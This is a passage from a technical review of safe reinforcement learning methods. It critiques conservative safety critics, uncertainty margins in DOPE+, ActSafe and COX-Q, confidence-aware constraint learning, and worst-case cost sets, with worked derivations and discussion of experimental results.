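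In simulation the critic still helped. With it, an agent crossing a narrow bridge between lava pits fell in 1% of attempts. A four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 metres per second fell about 5% of the time while learning to walk at 0.4 metres per second, and about three times as often without the critic. In a cube-turning task for a robot hand, the agent with the critic dropped the cube least often, but an unconstrained agent performed the task better.

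Some of the critic's overestimation of danger was unintended. Early in training, it rated most actions as likely to fail and rejected safe ones. Data from a reckless early policy can cause this, because even a safe action looks dangerous if reckless ones follow it. Srinivasan and colleagues reduced the problem by training the critic on a small store of recent runs. Critics of this kind are still used as baselines. *SEVI* (2026), for example, compares one with critics that also estimate their own uncertainty.

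### Reversing conservative Q-learning

CSC adapts its overestimation from *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which addresses learning from a fixed dataset. Estimates of future reward can be far too high for actions that are rare in the dataset, and a policy trained to maximise those estimates will favour the overestimated actions. The paper adds a penalty that lowers the estimates for actions the policy chooses more often than they appear in the dataset. The resulting estimate of the policy's value is a lower bound on the true value under certain conditions, including that the policy changes slowly.

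For a probability of failure, the safe side is the high side, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues reverse the sign of the penalty. Their critic minimises

$$\alpha\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[\hat Q_c(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\hat Q_c(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\big(\hat Q_c(s,a)-y(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $D$ is the replay buffer, a store of the agent's past experience, $y$ is the Bellman target and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term raises the estimates for actions that the current policy would choose. The second lowers them for actions in the buffer, and the third keeps every estimate near its target.

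The effect on a single action is easiest to see if the critic is a table with a separate entry for each state and action. In a given state, let $\pi(a)$ be the probability that the policy chooses action $a$, and let $\beta(a)$ be that action's share of the buffer. The loss for that state is

$$\sum_a \Big[-\alpha\,\pi(a)\,\hat Q_c(a) + \alpha\,\beta(a)\,\hat Q_c(a) + \tfrac12\,\beta(a)\big(\hat Q_c(a)-y(a)\big)^2\Big]$$

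At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each entry is zero:

$$-\alpha\,\pi(a) + \alpha\,\beta(a) + \beta(a)\big(\hat Q_c(a)-y(a)\big) = 0$$

Solving for the estimate gives

$$\hat Q_c(a) = y(a) + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}-1\right)$$

The loss raises the estimated chance of failure for actions that the policy chooses more often than they appear in the data, and lowers it for actions that the policy chooses less often.

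| Action | Policy probability | Data probability | Shift from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.06 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.06 |

Averaged over the policy's choices, the shift is $0.8 \times 0.06 - 0.2 \times 0.06 = +0.036$. In general, this average is

$$\alpha\sum_a \frac{\big(\pi(a)-\beta(a)\big)^2}{\beta(a)}$$

which is never negative. The sum is the Pearson chi-squared divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, and *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the same quantity for the gap that the original penalty creates. The critic thus overestimates the policy's average chance of failure, as intended. But the shifts always average to zero over the data, so whenever the policy and the data differ, the loss must push some action's estimate below its target.

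This matters because the agent screens each action individually. Suppose the targets are correct, action A leads to failure 1% of the time, and action B leads to failure 10% of the time. The threshold is 5%, and the critic's estimates are 7% for A and 4% for B, so the agent rejects the safer action and allows the more dangerous one.

With repeated updates, each target also includes the overestimation in the estimates for later states. With a discount of 0.99, if every later state had the same mismatch between policy and data, this would add about 3.6 to the estimates, which far outweighs B's −0.06. But CSC caps the critic at 1, the maximum for a probability, so A and B would both get an estimate of 1 and the critic could no longer be used to rank them. If the mismatch varied across states, the result would depend on where it occurred. The loss alone doesn't guarantee that any particular estimate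 is too high, or that the critic ranks two actions correctly.

The shift is also a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty. If the policy picks each of two actions half the time and the buffer contains one attempt at each, the shift is zero, although two attempts provide very little evidence about the risk.

Taking the highest estimate from several critics avoids the uneven shift, because the result is at least as high as each critic's estimate for every action. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with an ensemble of cost critics and describes it as a heuristic.

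### From the critic to the action

CSC uses the critic twice, once when it updates the policy and once when the agent acts. The update looks for the policy with the highest expected reward that meets two conditions:

$$\hat J_c(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A_c(s,a)\big] \le d \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi)\big] \le \delta$$

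In the first condition, $d$ is the cost limit, here a probability of failure, and $\hat J_c(\pi_{\text{old}})$ is the share of episodes in the previous batch that failed. The cost advantage $\hat A_c$ is how much more dangerous an action is, by the critic's estimate, than the old policy's average action in the same state. If the old policy failed in 2% of episodes, the limit is 5% and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the new policy's average cost advantage can be at most $0.01 \times 0.03 = 0.0003$.

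The second condition limits the KL divergence, which measures how much the action probabilities have changed. The critic is trained on states that earlier policies visited, and a very different policy could reach states where the critic's estimates are unreliable. Bharadhwaj and colleagues enforce the failure limit with a Lagrange multiplier. They enforce the KL limit by shrinking the update step up to 20 times, and if the step is still too large, they leave the policy unchanged.

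When the agent acts, it draws an action from the policy and checks whether the critic's estimate is below

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)\big(d-\hat J_c(\pi_{\text{old}})\big)$$

If an action's estimated chance of failure is above the threshold, the agent draws another action, up to 100 times. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. The threshold changes with each batch and becomes stricter after a recent run of failures.

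The threshold is only 0.0003 in the example above, so the critic would have to be accurate to the fourth decimal place for the check to be meaningful. In the first batch, CSC sets the old failure rate equal to the limit, which makes the threshold exactly zero. If the recent failure rate is above the limit, the threshold is negative, and no valid probability estimate can pass. If the cost limit is zero, the threshold can never be positive at any point in training. The fallback probably decides many of the agent's actions, especially early on.

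The critic's ranking of actions may determine every choice the agent makes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues describe the check in two ways: as a loop that stops at the first acceptable action, and as one that runs 100 times and then takes the acceptable action with the lowest estimated chance of failure. In the second version, the agent takes the action with the lowest of the 100 estimates whether or not any of them passes, so the threshold has no effect on its choice.

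Always taking the lowest estimate makes the critic's underestimates more harmful. In the two-action example, the policy chooses B only one time in five, but if the loop runs through all 100 draws, the chance that B never appears is about two in ten billion, so the agent will practically always take B. B then enters the buffer far more often than the policy would choose it, which lowers its estimate further. Once B makes up 95% of the buffer, the shift is −0.08 for B and +1.5 for A, which puts A's estimate at the cap of 1. The agent now treats A, the safer action, as certain to fail and no longer makes the attempts that would correct this estimate.

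Real training might not end this way, because the policy update would shift probability towards B and shrink the mismatch, and because a neural network, unlike a table, shares information between similar actions. The example shows only that the loss and the screening rule can reinforce an error about a single action even when the critic is pessimistic on average.

### What the failure bounds establish

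Theorem 1 of Bharadhwaj and colleagues bounds the failure probability of each new policy. With probability at least $1-\omega$,

$$J_c(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\zeta$ is the error from measuring the old policy's failure rate on a limited number of episodes, and it shrinks with more episodes. $\Delta$ is the amount by which the critic overestimates the average cost advantage. $A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value, in any state, of the new policy's average cost advantage. The theorem assumes that the update solves the constrained problem, that $\Delta$ is positive and that the critic's estimate for every executed action is below the threshold. The fallback breaks the last assumption whenever it takes an action whose estimate is above the threshold. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that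 this happens early in training, when the critic is inaccurate, and report that the guarantee holds for most of training.

The last term of the bound allows for the change in policy. In their experiments $\gamma$ was 0.99 and $\delta$ was 0.01. If $A_{\max}$ is 0.1,

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}\times 0.99\times 0.1}{0.01^2} \approx 140$$

A bound of 140 on a probability is uninformative, since every policy satisfies it. Reducing this term to 0.01 would require a KL limit of about $5\times10^{-11}$, and the policy would then hardly change between updates.

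Overestimation can reduce the bound, because the theorem subtracts $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\Delta$ at these settings. Bharadhwaj and colleagues conclude that a large enough $\alpha$ keeps every new policy within the limit, but cancelling 140 requires a $\Delta$ of 1.4. If the critic's values stay between 0 and 1 and the true average advantage is at most 0.1 in magnitude, $\Delta$ can't exceed 1.1, which leaves a bound of at least 30. Under their worst-case assumption, an $A_{\max}$ of 2, the condition they derive requires a $\Delta$ of more than 28 at these settings, which no critic capped at 1 can meet. CSC's policies may still be safe, but the evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

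The proof discounts later failures, which weakens the bound further. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that is certain to fail at step 300 has an expected cost of $0.99^{300}\approx0.049$, which is within a limit of 0.05. The algorithm counts failures in the previous batch without discounting, which is safer.

Theorem 3 concerns the total number of failures during training. If the limit shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$ over the training iterations, the total after $T$ steps grows no faster than

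$$O\big(\sqrt{|S|\,|A|\,T}\big)$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Four times as much experience would then at most double the bound, and the number of failures per step would tend to zero. The theorem requires finite numbers of states and actions, but robots with continuous sensor readings and motor commands have infinitely many of both.

The proof adds up the bound from Theorem 1 over all iterations and drops the overestimation and policy-change terms together. This is valid only if the overestimation outweighs the policy change over all of training. Otherwise, the policy-change term adds a fixed amount at every iteration, and the bound grows in proportion to the number of iterations. The overestimation can't be large enough at the settings above. The main experiments also kept the limit fixed instead of shrinking it, so they don't test Theorem 3.

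Theorem 2 is meant to show that the safety constraint slows learning only mildly. Its proof requires the Lagrange multiplier to fall at every update, which can't happen while the policy exceeds the limit, so again only the experiments support the claim.

### Results on five simulated tasks

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested CSC on five simulated robot tasks, with four random seeds and episodes of 500 steps. In two tasks, a point-like agent or a car had to reach a goal while avoiding traps, and failed after spending 25 steps inside them. In two others, a robot arm pushed a block across a table and failed if the block toppled or left a marked area. In the fifth, a four-legged Laikago robot failed if it fell. Because walking was so difficult, every method started from a controller that could already keep the robot standing.

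Bharadhwaj and colleagues compared CSC with a standard unconstrained algorithm, the same algorithm with 10 subtracted from the reward for each failure, and two safe methods. The first safe method, constrained policy optimization (CPO), also limits expected cost at each update. The second, which they adapted from Leave No Trace, replaces the conservative critic with an ensemble of 20 critics. Leave No Trace is an earlier method that trains a second policy to return the agent to a safe state.

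CSC reduced the rate of failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, and its task reward was similar or better. The ensemble and CPO also ended up with almost no failures per episode, but CSC reached that level much earlier in training.

The size of the improvement is harder to judge. The appendix plots cumulative failures for all five tasks but doesn't state the totals, so the 50% can't be converted into a number of falls or dropped blocks. The limit is 0.03 in the main comparison and 0.05 in the appendix's fuller version. CPO was also at a disadvantage because it was designed for continuously varying costs, but these tasks provided only a failure signal.

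The comparison with the ensemble is the closest test of the conservative loss, since both methods use a safety critic and differ mainly in how they train it. It favours CSC but doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from overestimation. Bharadhwaj and colleagues found nearly the same performance with $\alpha$ at 0.05, 0.5 and 5, although the tabular shift is a hundred times larger at 5 than at 0.05. The cap may have hidden the difference, or much of the benefit may have come from choosing the lowest estimate among many draws, which would also help with an ordinary critic. A run with $\alpha$ at zero and everything else unchanged would separate these explanations. *SEVI* makes this kind of comparison, using the same recovery controller in every version and changing only the critic and the rule for checking actions.

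As expected, lowering the limit reduced the failures per episode in every task and slowed the improvement in reward. Later work treats excessive caution as a common weakness of safe reinforcement learning. For that reason, *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a critic's pessimism according to its uncertainty.

Even with a limit of zero, CSC had quite a few failures, mostly early in training. Average failures fell quickly after about 500 episodes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute the early failures mainly to errors in the untrained critic. Until the first failure, every recorded cost is 0, so the data don't show which actions are dangerous. The penalty can raise the critic's estimates during this period, but it raises them based on the mismatch between policy and data, which may be unrelated to the actual hazards.

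Giving the critic information about danger before the first failure can help. In the car task, Bharadhwaj and colleagues added 1,000 recorded steps to the buffer before training, each marked safe or unsafe according to whether the car was in a trap. Every method then failed less often, and CSC benefited especially. They also tried signaling every step inside a trap, so the critic could learn about danger before the car had been there for 25 steps, which counts as a failure. CSC again had significantly fewer failures than the other methods. Both changes require someone to identify the traps in advance, which is feasible in a simulated maze but much harder when the hazards are unknown.

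## Adding a margin for uncertainty to the predicted cost

CSC raises its estimates according to the mismatch between the policy and the data, which is a poor guide to how much data there is. A more direct approach is to measure how uncertain each prediction is and add a multiple of that uncertainty to the predicted cost. The agent then solves

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(\hat c(s_t,a_t)+\beta\,\sigma(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]\le d$$

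where $\hat c$ is the predicted cost, $\sigma$ measures epistemic uncertainty and $\beta$ sets the size of the margin. The margin is large for actions the agent has rarely tried and shrinks as it tries them more often.

The main reason to add a margin is that training tends to select policies whose costs the model underestimates. Suppose the limit is a 5% failure rate, and a designer tests twenty policies that each fail in 6% of runs. With 100 test runs per policy, there is a 69% chance that at least one fails no more than twice and so appears to be well under the limit. Training makes the same kind of selection among far more policies as it searches for high reward and low predicted cost.

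A margin protects against this selection if it is larger than the model's error in every state and action at once. If $c \le \hat c + \beta\sigma$ everywhere and the dynamics are known, then

$$J_c(\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t(\hat c+\beta\sigma)\Big] \;\le\; d$$

for every policy that meets the padded constraint, however the agent found it. The cost model can be quite inaccurate, as long as the margin covers its errors. The padded cost also works with existing constrained optimisers.

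An agent that avoids an action never collects the data that would shrink the margin on that action's predicted cost. Methods that add a margin therefore need a safe starting policy and some incentive to explore.

### From a hundred visits to ten thousand

In a problem with few states and actions, the agent can count how often it has tried each action in each state and how often a violation followed. Hoeffding's inequality turns the counts into a margin. After $n$ independent visits with an observed violation rate $\hat p$, the true rate is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no higher than

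$$\hat p + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

At 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05. Two violations in 100 visits give an upper bound of $0.02 + 0.122 = 0.142$. The same rate over 10,000 visits gives $0.02 + 0.012 = 0.032$. If the limit for this action is 0.05, the agent must avoid it after 100 visits but may take it after 10,000. At this rate, the bound would first meet the limit at about 1,665 visits.

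Hoeffding's margin doesn't depend on how often violations occur, so it is larger than necessary when they are rare. For two violations in 100 visits, an exact calculation gives an upper bound of about 0.062, compared with 0.142 from Hoeffding. Bernstein bounds, which also use the observed variance, give smaller margins than Hoeffding once there is enough data. At 10,000 visits, one standard version has a margin of 0.005 instead of 0.012.

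The bound above covers one action in one state, but the argument about selection requires the bounds for all combinations of state and action to hold at the same time. The usual solution is to divide the permitted chance of error equally among them. With 1,000 combinations, each gets $\delta = 0.00005$, and the margin at 100 visits rises from 0.122 to 0.223, which is less than double.

A designer who only wants to check a finished policy can avoid this by testing it on data not used in training. For a language model whose learned cost lies between 0 and 1, the average over 1,000 new prompts has a margin of 0.039 at 95% confidence. However, that margin accounts only for chance in which prompts were chosen. If the cost model gives low costs to some kind of harmful reply, testing more prompts will shrink the margin without correcting the average. Bounding the true rate of harmful replies would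 require people to judge the replies, with $n$ as the number judged.

### Pessimistic costs and optimistic rewards

In *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) build such margins into an algorithm called DOPE+. It learns the rewards, costs and dynamics together in a problem with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. The policy's expected cost must stay within the limit in every episode, so a low cost in one episode can't offset a high cost in another.

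Before episode $k$, DOPE+ assigns each combination of state, action and step the cost

$$\hat g_k = \bar g_k + R_k + U_k, \qquad R_k=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(HSAK/\delta)}{\max\{1,N_k\}}}$$

where $\bar g_k$ is the average observed cost and $N_k$ is the number of earlier visits. $R_k$ is a Hoeffding margin for the cost, and the logarithm makes it large enough to hold for every combination in every episode. $U_k$ is a margin for the dynamics. It is necessary because a robot that knows exactly what a fall costs may still underestimate how often an icy path leads to one.

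DOPE+ then chooses a policy together with a dynamics model from the plausible set, so as to maximise an optimistic estimate of reward while keeping the padded cost within the limit. This means that it checks the constraint under a favourable model, which would normally be unsafe. $U_k$ makes up for it, because it is at least as large as any underestimate that a model in the set can cause. If $V^\pi(g,P)$ is the expected total of $g$ under dynamics $P$, the proof of safety is one line:

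$$V^{\pi_k}(g,P)\;\le\; V^{\pi_k}(g,P_k)+V^{\pi_k}(U_k,P_k)\;\le\; V^{\pi_k}(\hat g_k,P_k)\;\le\; d$$

Here $g$ and $P$ are the true cost and dynamics, and $P_k$ is the model that DOPE+ chose. With probability at least $1-14\delta$, this holds in every episode.

Pessimism about costs alone would keep the agent on familiar actions. DOPE+ therefore adds a bonus to the estimated reward, up to a cap:

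$$\frac{3H}{d-d_b}\,R_k+\frac{H}{d-d_b}\,U_k$$

where $d_b$ is the expected cost of a policy already known to be safe. Lack of data now makes an action look both more dangerous and more rewarding, so the agent tries uncertain actions when it has room under the limit.

That room is the gap $d-d_b$. Suppose the limit is 10, the best policy costs exactly 10, and uncertainty adds 1 to the estimated cost of every policy. The best policy now comes to 11 and fails. A mixture that follows it with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise follows the known safe policy passes if

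$$10\alpha + d_b(1-\alpha)+1\le 10$$

If the safe policy has a cost of 6, $\alpha$ can be as high as 0.75. If its cost is 8, $\alpha$ can be at most 0.5, and if its cost is 9, the mixture can't include the best policy. Yu and colleagues use mixtures like this in their proof to bound how much reward the agent gives up.

They measure that loss as regret, the total reward the agent misses compared with always following the best policy that respects the limit. Leaving out logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with the number of episodes, the bound on regret is

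$$\frac{H^{2.5}\,S\sqrt{AK}}{d-d_b}$$

Like the bound on CSC's total failures, this bound grows with the square root of the amount of experience. Halving the gap doubles the bound. If the gap is a fixed fraction of $H$, the bound becomes $H^{1.5}S\sqrt{AK}$, which is within a factor of about $\sqrt S$ of the best any algorithm can guarantee.

The agent needs to know both the safe policy and its exact expected cost, because at first the margins are so large that no policy satisfies the constraint once they are added. DOPE+ runs the safe policy for on the order of $H^3S^2A/(d-d_b)^2$ episodes before it tries anything else, so halving the gap $d-d_b$ makes this phase four times as long. In practice, a team may trust a controller without knowing its true cost precisely. An estimate of that cost would need its own margin, which would use up part of the gap.

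DOPE+ improves on its predecessor, DOPE, by replacing the main coefficient in the dynamics margin, $2H$, with $8\sqrt H$, which is smaller when episodes are longer than 16 steps. But the new margin also has extra terms, one of which is at least $10^4H^2S^2/N_k$. Yu and colleagues tested DOPE+ on a problem with three states, 30 steps per episode and 200,000 episodes. Even in the last episode, this term is at least 405, although a single step costs at most 1. With that margin added, no policy would meet the cost limit, so the agent would follow the known safe policy throughout the experiment. But DOPE+ had lower regret than DOPE, with no violations by either, so the experiment presumably used much smaller margins than the theorem requires. If so, the lack of violations is encouraging, but it was observed on a toy problem and the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

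### ActSafe: a known cost and uncertain dynamics

Counting visits to each situation doesn't work for a robot with a camera, because it will never see exactly the same image twice. The robot needs a model that generalises from similar situations and estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. A Gaussian process does this for small problems, with error bars that widen with distance from the data. With neural networks, the margin is usually based on how much an ensemble's predictions disagree. Unlike a margin based on counts, this one can be small in a situation the agent has never met.

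*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) bases its margin entirely on uncertainty about the dynamics. It assumes that the agent knows the cost function exactly and is uncertain only about how its actions change the state. For example, a robot may know that hitting a vase costs 1 but not how far it will slide after braking. The method offers no protection against a wrong cost function. If the function wrongly gives breaking a vase a cost of 0, the dynamics models may all predict that the vase will break, and the margin will be close to zero because they agree.

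In the theoretical version, the agent keeps a set of plausible dynamics models and assumes a policy's cost is the highest that any of them predicts. It starts with at least one policy known to be safe and adds others once it can show that they are safe.

Learning then has two phases. In the first, the agent ignores the task and earns reward for visiting states where its dynamics model is uncertain, using only policies in the safe set. The new data reduce the uncertainty, so more policies qualify as safe. In the second, the agent maximises the task reward within the enlarged set. An agent that pursued only the task reward would mostly learn about the routes it already used, and the best policy might require crossing a region it had no reason to explore.

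As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode's policy stays within the limit and the agent gets close, within a finite number of episodes, to the best policy it can safely reach. The proof assumes random noise of a known form and dynamics smooth enough for a Gaussian process to describe. The bound on the length of the first phase grows with the sixth power of the episode length, so episodes of 1,000 steps contribute a factor of $10^{18}$. The proof therefore shows that safe exploration can eventually succeed, but not that it can do so in a practical number of episodes.

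The practical version is simpler. It trains an ensemble of neural networks to predict what happens next and constrains

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\big)\Big]$$

where $\sigma_n$ is the networks' disagreement about the next state and $\lambda$ converts it into units of cost. (This $\lambda$ is a fixed setting, not a Lagrange multiplier.) If the limit is 25, a policy with a predicted cost of 10 and a margin of 20 fails. Once further data have halved the disagreement, the same policy comes to 20 and passes. Earlier work proved that a suitable $\lambda$ makes the padded cost a true upper bound, but As and colleagues choose $\lambda$ as an ordinary tuning parameter, so the safety theorem doesn't carry over.

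The clearest test of the margin used a Gaussian process on a pendulum that must not swing faster than a set speed. The cost was the amount by which the pendulum exceeded that speed, and the limit was zero. ActSafe incurred no cost during ten episodes of exploration. The same algorithm without the margin broke the constraint, and so did OPAX, an earlier method that explores without regard to safety. In exchange, ActSafe ended with a lower final reward than either.

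For the camera-based tasks in Safety Gym, the cost limit was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. ActSafe broke the constraint significantly less than three other methods on every task with a simple robot, but earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, an earlier method that also learns a dynamics model. As and colleagues plot the average costs without giving the values, so it is hard to tell how far below 25 they stayed. In a harder set of three tasks, where the agent gets almost no reward until it is near its goal, ActSafe exceeded the limit only once.

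These results exclude the start of training, when every method collected 200,000 steps of data, or 200 full episodes, with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. As and colleagues explain that a randomly initialised network can't keep an agent safe without other knowledge. A team could collect this data under supervision or in a simulator. In one experiment, the agent trained in simulation for 300,000 steps before the researchers changed the strength of its motors and the friction of the floor. An agent with neither the margin nor ActSafe's usual optimiser didn't always stay safe after the change. With the margin, it was safer but sometimes did worse at the task.

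The choice of optimiser also affects whether the agent stays within the cost limit during training. ActSafe uses a barrier method, which adds a penalty that grows without bound as the predicted cost plus the margin approaches the limit, so the policy tends to stay below the limit throughout training. When As and colleagues replaced the barrier method with a Lagrangian method but kept the margin, the agent exceeded the limit during training.

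Restricting exploration can speed it up. In a task where a moving cart must swing a pole upright without leaving a marked area, ActSafe learned enough to succeed after a million steps of exploration. OPAX, which could also explore unsafe states, failed with a million steps and succeeded with 1.25 million. ActSafe had a smaller space to explore, and in this task that space contained the useful states.

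### COX-Q: cautious policies and optimistic exploration

A margin can also be added to a safety critic's estimate of total future cost. In this case, the agent observes the true cost of each step, but the total is uncertain. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) does this in a method called COX-Q. The method reuses old experience many times, so it needs fewer new and possibly dangerous interactions than methods that learn only from the latest policy's runs.

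COX-Q trains five cost critics, each of which predicts a series of quantiles instead of one average. The quantiles describe how the future cost may vary from run to run. For example, if an action leads to a cost of 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, the average is 1, but the worst half of outcomes averages 2. The spread of one critic's quantiles reflects chance, while differences between the critics' predictions for the same quantile reflect epistemic uncertainty, which COX-Q measures as the standard deviation of those predictions.

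COX-Q biases its cost estimates upward when it updates the policy. In the speed-limit tasks, it pools the quantiles from all the critics and discards some of the lowest. In the navigation tasks, where discarding quantiles can slow learning too much, it keeps them all and uses an upper estimate based on the worst half of outcomes.

During data collection, COX-Q instead subtracts three standard deviations from each cost quantile and adds three or four to each reward quantile, so uncertain actions look safer and more rewarding than the critics predict. This makes COX-Q more likely to try actions that may turn out better than expected. If the predicted cost is over the limit, COX-Q also adjusts the direction of exploration so that exploring neither raises the cost nor lowers the reward according to these optimistic estimates.

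A separate rule controls how far the agent may move from its policy's usual action:

$$\eta^*=\min\left(\eta,\ \frac{d-\hat Q_c^{\text{mean}}}{s}\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the longest step allowed, $\hat Q_c^{\text{mean}}$ is the critics' mean estimate, and $s$ is how fast that estimate rises in the chosen direction. If the mean estimate is 8, the limit is 10 and the estimate rises by 4 per unit, the step can be at most 0.5. If the estimate is already over the limit and would rise further, the agent doesn't move. If the estimate would fall, the agent takes the full step.

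This rule uses the mean with no margin, so COX-Q is conservative when training the policy but not when controlling the cost of exploration. Li, Kooij and Spaan acknowledge that the rule assumes accurate critics and doesn't effectively control the cost early in training, when exploration is most dangerous.

On four simulated robots with speed limits, COX-Q's test costs quickly fell almost to zero and its data-collection costs stayed below the limit, which the main text gives as 5 per episode but the appendix gives as 25. In five navigation tasks with a limit of 10, training and test costs exceeded the limit early on but ended up below it. Collisions were so rare in the data that the critics underestimated the cost. COX-Q's exploration rule made little difference in these tasks, and Li, Kooij and Spaan conclude that underestimation of the cost, not the way the agent explores, is the main obstacle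 when costs are rare.

Only the driving tests have numerical results. Colliding, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side each had a cost of 10, and the limit was 0.01 per episode, which allowed about one failure in 1,000 episodes. The table compares COX-Q with CAL, which uses cautious cost estimates but doesn't explore optimistically, and with a version of ORAC, which explores optimistically without controlling the resulting cost.

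| Scenario | Failures in 2,000 test runs (CAL / ORAC / COX-Q) | COX-Q's average test cost | Unsafe events in training (CAL / ORAC / COX-Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 193 / 100 / 103 | 0.52 | 1,544 / 3,215 / 1,665 |
| Intersection | 24 / 19 / 14 | 0.07 | 739 / 3,589 / 1,123 |
| T-junction | 36 / 33 / 21 | 0.11 | 1,675 / 3,837 / 1,794 |

COX-Q's average cost, calculated from its failures, was about 7 times the limit at the intersection, 10 times at the T-junction and 50 times when overtaking. Li, Kooij and Spaan deliberately set the limit so low that the car's cost would stay above it during training, so that the car would reduce the cost as far as possible. They also note that cars in the simulator change lanes instantly and without signalling, which makes some collisions hard to avoid. The results therefore show which method drives more safely, but no method came close to meeting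 the limit.

COX-Q's exploration rule reduced harm in training, with 48% to 69% fewer unsafe events than ORAC. It also avoided ORAC's long waits before overtaking, which made 887 of ORAC's 2,000 test runs time out. But CAL had fewer unsafe events in training than COX-Q in all three scenarios. Each method trained only once per scenario, and the difference between 14 and 19 failures at the intersection could be due to chance.

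The critics' disagreement may also be too small where it matters most. All five learn from the same pooled quantiles, so their errors tend to be similar. Li, Kooij and Spaan say the method's major limitation is the reliability of this uncertainty estimate.

### Choosing a confidence level for constraints learned from demonstrations

ActSafe and COX-Q both take the cost of a step as given, but a constraint that an agent infers from demonstrations is itself uncertain. Earlier Bayesian methods learn a probability distribution over possible constraints but enforce only its mean. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the mean with a value that depends on the confidence level the designer chooses.

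Let $\phi(\tau)$ be the fraction of people who would judge a run $\tau$ to be safe. The agent doesn't know this fraction, so a neural network compares the run with each expert demonstration and produces the two parameters of a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. For a confidence level $q$, such as 0.9, the method uses the value $\phi^*$ for which

$$P\big(\phi(\tau)\ge\phi^*(\tau)\big)= q$$

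Beta distributions with parameters (9, 1) and (90, 10) both have a mean of 0.9, but the second represents about ten times as much evidence. A method that uses only the mean treats them the same. At 90% confidence, $\phi^*$ is 0.77 for the first and 0.86 for the second. The difference between the mean and $\phi^*$ acts as a margin, which shrinks from 0.13 to 0.04 as the evidence grows.

The designer can also use this to tell whether there are enough demonstrations. With too few, the constraint at the chosen confidence level is very strict and the resulting policy earns little reward. If the reward is below what the task requires, the designer can collect more demonstrations and infer a looser constraint at the same confidence level. In a simulated walking task at 80% confidence, reward rose as the number of demonstrations went from 100 to 200 to 300. The designer can instead accept a lower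 confidence level. With 150 demonstrations in the same task, both the violation rate and the reward fell as the confidence level rose from 30% to 90%.

Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues claim that, with the chosen confidence, the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one. To support this, they measured the violation rate, the share of runs that break the true constraint. At 70% confidence, the rate was below 30% in four of five simulated robot tasks. In the fifth, a pendulum task, every method did badly, but theirs did best. At 80% confidence, the rate in the walking task was below 20% for all three numbers of demonstrations they tried. On simulated highways built from recordings of human drivers, their method had fewer violations and more reward than four alternatives.

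However, a violation rate below 30% isn't the same as 70% confidence in the constraint. Suppose the true speed limit is 100 and the method learns a limit of 110. An agent that gains from driving fast will drive at 110 in every run, for a violation rate of 100%. If the method learned a strict enough limit in 70% of attempts, 70% of the agents might never violate the constraint and the rest might always do so. The average rate across many agents would be 30%, but a team deploys one agent and wouldn't know which kind it had. A direct test of the confidence claim would repeat the whole procedure with new demonstrations and count how often the learned constraint was at least as strict as the true one.

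The confidence level also applies to each run separately, so, as with the twenty policies, an agent that searches for high-reward runs will tend to find those whose safety the network overestimates. The Beta distribution comes from that same network, so its parameters may represent far more evidence than the demonstrations provide, especially for runs unlike any the experts demonstrated. More demonstrations help only if they resemble the runs the agent is considering. For example, a thousand recordings of careful driving on dry roads contain little information about which speeds are safe on ice.

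## Allowing only actions that every consistent cost model accepts

A margin condenses the uncertainty about an action into one number. The worst-case rule keeps the whole plausible set of cost models and allows an action only if every model in the set puts its cost within the limit. If $\mathcal C$ is the plausible set, $c^*$ the true cost and $d$ the limit, the proof that an allowed action is safe takes two lines:

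$$c^*(s,a)\;\le\;\max_{c\in\mathcal C}c(s,a)\qquad\text{because } c^*\text{ is in }\mathcal C$$

$$\max_{c\in\mathcal C}c(s,a)\;\le\;d\qquad\text{because every model in }\mathcal C\text{ accepts the action}$$

The same proof works for a whole policy, with its expected total cost $J_c(\pi)$ in place of $c(s,a)$.

The argument depends on its first line, the coverage assumption. As with a margin that covers every error, it doesn't matter how the agent found the action or how inaccurate most of the models are. If coverage holds with 95% probability, all the allowed actions are safe at once with at least 95% probability.

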